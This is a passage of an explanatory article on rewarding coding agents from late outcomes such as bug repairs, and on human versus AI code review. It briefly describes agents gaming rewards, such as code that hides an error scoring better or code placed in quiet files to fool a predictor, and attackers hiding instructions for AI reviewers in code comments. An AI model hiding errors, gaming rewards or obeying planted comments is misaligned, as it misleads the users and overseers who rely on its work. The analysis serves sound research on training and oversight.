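Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make gaming harder to get away with because they complain if the work isn't done. This is an advantage over a fixed set of tests, but only for problems users can see in time, and Composer receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Code that hides an error could earn a better reward than code that reports it, because the user sees a program that seems to work. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but it describes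 gaps of a few hours, not months.

### Why rewards that arrive after months are difficult

Before a laboratory can train on a bug that was fixed later, it must find the change that caused the bug. The standard method is the SZZ algorithm, named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. Like the vulnerability tracing described earlier, it finds the commit that last edited the lines a bug fix changed. It then treats that commit as the likely cause unless it came after the bug report.

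The result is often wrong. If a developer reformatted the faulty line in May, the search may stop there and identify the formatting change as the cause. A fix may include unrelated edits, and tracing those leads to commits that didn't cause the bug. The agent's line may also have been correct until somebody changed the code it depended on. Later versions of SZZ skip changes to spacing and comments, but that solves only the simplest of these problems.

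Bugs caused by missing code are worse for training, because basic SZZ can't trace a bug to its origin when the fix only adds lines. An agent trained on these labels would be penalized for writing a faulty permission check but not for omitting the check entirely.

Much of the harm also hasn't appeared when the laboratory needs the data. Suppose 40 of 1,000 changes have needed a fix within 30 days. If older data show that half of all fixes arrive by then, the expected total is:

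expected fixes = fixes seen so far ÷ share that usually arrive by this age = 40 ÷ 0.5 = 80

Treating the other 960 changes as sound would therefore mislabel about 40 of them. It would also make newer models look better than older ones. Suppose an older model's changes have needed 60 fixes per 1,000 after 180 days, when 90% of fixes have usually arrived. Its expected total is about 67, compared with about 80 for the newer model, so the newer model is probably worse even though it has fewer fixes so far.

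The estimate of 80 is rough, since chance alone gives a range of about 56 to 104. The share of bugs found in the first month can also change. If better tools raise it to 70%, the same 40 fixes imply a total of only 57.

The correction estimates how many changes will fail but not which ones, and training needs a reward for each change. A laboratory could count each early fix twice to stand in for a later one, and online advertisers use related corrections for purchases made days after a click. But the bugs that people find early are probably the obvious ones, such as crashes, so double counting would train an agent more strongly to avoid crashes without teaching it anything about security flaws that take a year to find.

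Human edits make the signal even less reliable. If a reviewer repairs an agent's patch before merging it, the code may last for years, and a reward based on that outcome would reinforce the agent's original mistake. Rejected patches have no late outcome. Because a project normally merges only one patch per task, a laboratory also cannot compare eight attempts at the same task, as it does in ordinary training.

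By the time results arrive, the model has usually been replaced. At one release every five hours, a result that takes 90 days would arrive 432 versions later. Researchers can reuse old attempts by weighting each one by how much more likely the new model is to take the same steps. But the weights quickly become extreme. If the new model is 10% more likely to take each of 100 steps, the attempt's weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, so a few old attempts could dominate the training.

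*Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (Iscan, 2026) describes a small prototype that links later results to earlier choices. It stores past fixes in a memory that an agent can search. When someone later confirms a fix, the system links it to the search that suggested it, with full confidence if the record identifies the search and 0.75 if the system has to infer it from recent activity. In a test of 200 cases, the system made the expected decision 80% of the time both with and without learning from feedback. The system doesn't train the agent's model, and Iscan warns that delayed rewards can credit the wrong choice.

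### Three ways to use late outcomes

A laboratory doesn't have to wait months for each reward to learn from late outcomes.

| Approach | Delay before feedback | What has been tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signals checked against late outcomes | Minutes to hours | Training on users' early reactions | Choosing those signals by how well they predict repairs months later |
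| Simulated follow-on tasks | Hours | Using such tasks to evaluate agents | Using success on them as a reward |
| Late data for evaluation only | Months | Comparing how much agent code users keep after fixed intervals | Holding back repair records to judge training methods |

In the first approach, a laboratory would take changes that are at least a year old and find which early signals predicted later repairs. It would then use those signals to reward new changes. This keeps feedback fast, but the predictor may rely on something other than the quality of the change. Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and recent activity predicted later edits better than the words in its code. An agent rewarded by a predictor like that could score well by putting its code in files with little recent activity. The laboratory would have to compare each change with changes to similar files, then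 check the predictor again after training, since training could break the relationship between the early signals and later repairs.

Simulated follow-on tasks directly test how well code supports later changes. After an agent finishes a task, a second agent receives its code and tries to implement requirements that the first agent never saw. If two versions pass the original tests, but the second agent completes three follow-on tasks with version A and only one with version B, version A gets a higher reward. The tasks in CodeThread and SlopCodeBench could provide a starting point, though a laboratory that trained on them would need different tasks for evaluation.

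This approach avoids SZZ and the long wait, and it lets researchers compare several attempts at the same task. Its main drawback is the extra computing. Each of Zhang and colleagues' training runs used 10,240 attempts, and three follow-on tasks per attempt would add 30,720 more. Running the follow-on tasks only for attempts that pass would reduce that number. The follow-on tests would also need auditing, since they could contain the same errors as the original ones. An agent might also learn to add needless options in case a later task used them, so the reward should account for the code's size and how much work later changes take.

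The third approach keeps late outcomes out of training and uses them to check whether training worked. Cursor does something similar to compare versions of its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *Continually improving agent harness* defines Cursor's measure, "Keep Rate", as the share of an agent's proposed code that remains in the user's codebase after fixed periods, but doesn't specify how long they are. Keep Rate has the same weakness as retention, since people sometimes keep bad code. Confirmed repairs would be a useful second measure.

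Late data can show whether a training method was sound, even after the model it produced has been replaced. If code from models with higher training rewards needed just as many repairs a year later, the laboratory would know to change the reward before training the next model. Errors in tracing also matter less for this purpose, because some average out over thousands of changes and the agent isn't trained to exploit them.

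The second and third approaches work best together. Laboratories can use follow-on tasks to reward each attempt quickly, and real repair records to check whether success on those tasks leads to fewer problems in practice. Training directly on repairs made months later is much harder to justify until laboratories can trace them more reliably.

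## How review and later checks can limit harm

A software team can act on late outcomes without training a model, by changing which code people review, which checks run before a merge and which tasks it gives to agents. The main constraint is reviewers' time, because AI tools produce more code for the same number of people to review.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Some of the researchers had also run the earlier Cursor study.

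| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The typical pull request grew, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting work into smaller pieces. AI probably caused only part of the increase. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the researchers estimate that AI raised output by about 46% at April 2026 levels of use. That figure is uncertain. Estimates of the average effect of adopting AI ranged from about 14% to 42%, and the two methods designed for staggered adoption gave the lowest estimates, neither of which was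 statistically significant at the 5% level.

The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. Reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than similar pull requests by the same author that were not AI-written.

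The evidence on quality is less clear. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But in their model, revert pull requests per developer still rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug-fix pull requests rose 2.6-fold, which would take them from about 14% of the total to about 20%. Some of that rise may come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which make fixes easier to recognise. The researchers had no issue-tracker data, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

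The study also ended too early to detect slow harm. The share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so in April 2026 much of the AI-written code was under six months old. The data include no measure of incidents or of how hard the code is to change.

At one company, output doubled and AI took over much of the reviewing within a year. These results may not be typical, because the company set no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was only 12% and not statistically significant. We also can't isolate how the loss of human review affected the code, because the volume of work, the tools and the review process all changed together.

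### Projects that merge without review

For each of 177 open-source projects, Xia and Miller estimated how often later commits changed lines written by agents relative to lines written by humans. They call this ratio the agent maintenance burden, although it includes new features and tidying as well as repairs. They then tested whether six characteristics of a project predicted its burden.

Of the six characteristics, only the share of pull requests merged without review significantly predicted the burden. Going from 0% to 100% unreviewed was associated with a burden 1.75 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 3.04). That is equivalent to an increase of about 6% for each additional 10 percentage points, compounded (95% confidence interval about 0.1% to 12%). Together, the six characteristics explained only 6.0% of the variation between projects.

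This is weak evidence that review helps. The researchers chose the six characteristics after exploring the data, and a single result this close to the significance threshold could easily be due to chance. The review rate covers all of a project's pull requests, so it doesn't show whether the agent code that later changed had gone unreviewed. Projects that skip review may also give agents rougher, more experimental work. The paper argues that weaker testing is also linked to a higher burden, but in its table the projects that changed test files more often had the higher burden, and that difference wasn't significant.

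### Automatic checks before merge

Automatic checks can catch some problems without using reviewers' time. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, tested a pipeline that finds and repairs security flaws in several steps:

1. A model writes a short Python program.
2. The scanners CodeQL and Bandit check it, while a second copy of the model reviews it for flaws.
3. The system adds advice and examples of real attacks to the reviewer's findings.
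4. The first model revises the program, and the scanners check it again.

Across four Claude models, the scanners initially found an average of 1.34 problems per program. Revisions based only on the reviewer's findings reduced this average by 42%, and revisions that also used the scanners' reports reduced it by 57%. The 42% is the fairer measure because the scanners had not guided those repairs. Between 15% and 22% of revisions introduced a new type of problem, so teams should check automatic repairs as carefully as the original code.

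The test used only 26 artificial tasks and did not check whether the revised programs still worked, so a model could have removed a flaw by removing the feature that contained it. In a real project, the pipeline would also need to run the project's tests after each repair.

### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer can look for any kind of bug, including those that no scanner rule covers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,800 review tasks built from real code changes that contained a bug people later confirmed. In its first five comments on each of the 1,000 open-source tasks, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

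Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that had got past the original review and surfaced after the merge, which is the result most relevant to late harm. The researchers also estimate that people and the AI together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs. That figure depends on the benchmark's design, because half the bugs came from human review comments and people automatically get credit for all of those and none of the others. The study also doesn't measure how many of the AI's other comments were wrong, and checking each one takes someone's time.

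AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that the changed lines alone didn't reveal. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on private company repositories, where such bugs were more common. Human reviewers were much better than AI reviewers at spotting maintainability problems, the kind most likely to slow later work. The models also accepted claims in the text they reviewed. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model accepted a faulty condition because a comment and the pull request's description both presented it as correct.

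AI review is useful as an extra check but weak as the only one. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, 55 of which were wrong. Even the best setting accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%), although it rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones. If one in six incoming patches were wrong, this reviewer would raise the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83% to 91%. Its true performance may be better, because in 32 of the 55 cases the task description may not have required what the failing test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool.

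### Whether a reviewer shares the author's blind spots

A second check helps less if it misses the same bugs as the first. If two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs, 9% will get past both when their misses are independent, but 30% will when they miss exactly the same bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family miss nearly the same bugs because they share training data and methods. It also points out that a reviewer with no specification can only compare the code with itself, not with what the code was supposed to do.

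The evidence supports a milder version of this argument. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 programs they had written that contained a proven security flaw, and identified 70 as vulnerable. Models can therefore catch many of their own mistakes when asked to review their code, but these models missed about a fifth.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced a security flaw. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws, and all eight missed the same 23. The best four each missed about a quarter. If their misses had been independent, those four would have had only about one missed flaw in common. This shows that adding reviewers brings diminishing returns. It doesn't show that similar training is the reason, since some flaws may be hard for anyone to see. In 68% of misses, the model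 commented on the right file but gave the wrong explanation. Such a comment might still lead a careful person to the flaw.

Review by a different model helps only if that model is good enough. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model write solutions to 116 programming problems and another correct them without running the code. The table gives the share of solutions that passed hidden tests.

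| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse. The reviewer's strength seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the writer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by a Claude model. One review by that Claude model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the Claude model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer.

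AI products mostly review their own work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified 248,641 agent pull requests that an AI had reviewed. In 84% of them, the same product was both author and reviewer. Two products can run the same model, so even a review by another product may not be independent.

### A design for acting on late outcomes

Checks before a merge will miss some problems, so a team also needs to learn from what happens afterwards. The steps below are based on the evidence but have not been tested as a programme.

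1. **Record how each change was made.** At merge, save the tool, the model version, the type of task and who reviewed the change, noting whether a human reviewer commented or only approved. Keep this outside the commit message, which a squash can erase. The company in the doubling study didn't log model versions, so the researchers couldn't see when developers switched models.
2. **Follow each month's changes for the same period.** Group changes by the month of their merge and count confirmed repairs within, say, 90 days. Wait until every change in the group is 90 days old before comparing it with other groups.
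3. **Compare like with like.** Match agent changes with human changes of similar size and purpose in equally busy files.
4. **Respond when repairs pass a preset limit.** Start by requiring human review for the type of change that failed. If the next groups are no better, stop giving agents that type of task. Relax the rule once repairs fall.

Setting the repair limit in advance prevents a team from explaining away a bad month. Suppose a team merges 200 agent changes a month, and 2.5% of its comparable human changes need a repair within 90 days. If agent changes needed repairs at the same rate, about five of each month's 200 would need one. With a limit of 11 repairs, the team would reach the limit by chance in only about 1% of months. If the agents' true repair rate were 5%, the team would reach it in about 42% of months, so it would have roughly an 80% chance of noticing the higher rate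 within three months of changes. These figures assume that changes fail independently, but changes to the same files often don't. Detecting a gap as small as the one Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found would take more than a year of changes.

The team may switch models before the 90 days are up, so rules about types of task will probably stay useful longer than rules about one model. A count at 30 days can serve as an early warning.

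Human-written changes may also become too rare for a fair comparison. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company carried its AI label. A team in that position could randomly assign low-risk changes to either full human review or AI review, then compare the later repairs to each group. This would measure what human review prevents, which neither the company study nor the comparison of 177 projects could do.

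### The case for lighter review

Reviewing every change carefully takes a lot of time. If a team merges 1,000 small changes and spends 20 minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 333 hours. If they prevent 20 later repairs, they save time only if the average repair would have taken more than about 17 hours. That seems unlikely for a minor internal tool, but one prevented mistake in code that handles payments could justify all the reviews. The calculation also leaves out what reviewers learn about the code, which they may need when something breaks.

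*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection altogether. It concedes that a model may miss the kinds of flaws it tends to write, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a code comment. To reduce missed flaws, it mainly proposes requiring several agents, preferably based on different models, to agree before a merge. Agreement between models has limits, since eight models missed 23 of 265 flaws, but human reviewers had let all 265 through.

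Xia and Miller object that human review also keeps changes to a pace people can follow. They argue that once a project depends on merging at an automated pace, it would fall behind if it brought human reviewers back. They present this as an argument rather than a finding because their data don't compare AI review with human review.

Agents can also reduce old debt. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added. If a later agent can easily clean up a long function or some repeated code, a team may be right to merge the code now and fix it when someone next needs to change it. Waiting is riskier with hidden bugs and security flaws, which other agents may copy in the meantime.

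Some code, such as a prototype that a team deletes after three weeks, won't last long enough for its technical debt to matter. The danger is that people start to rely on such code and the team keeps it. A team could allow light review as long as the code handles no private data and has a deletion date, and require a full review before anyone extends that date.
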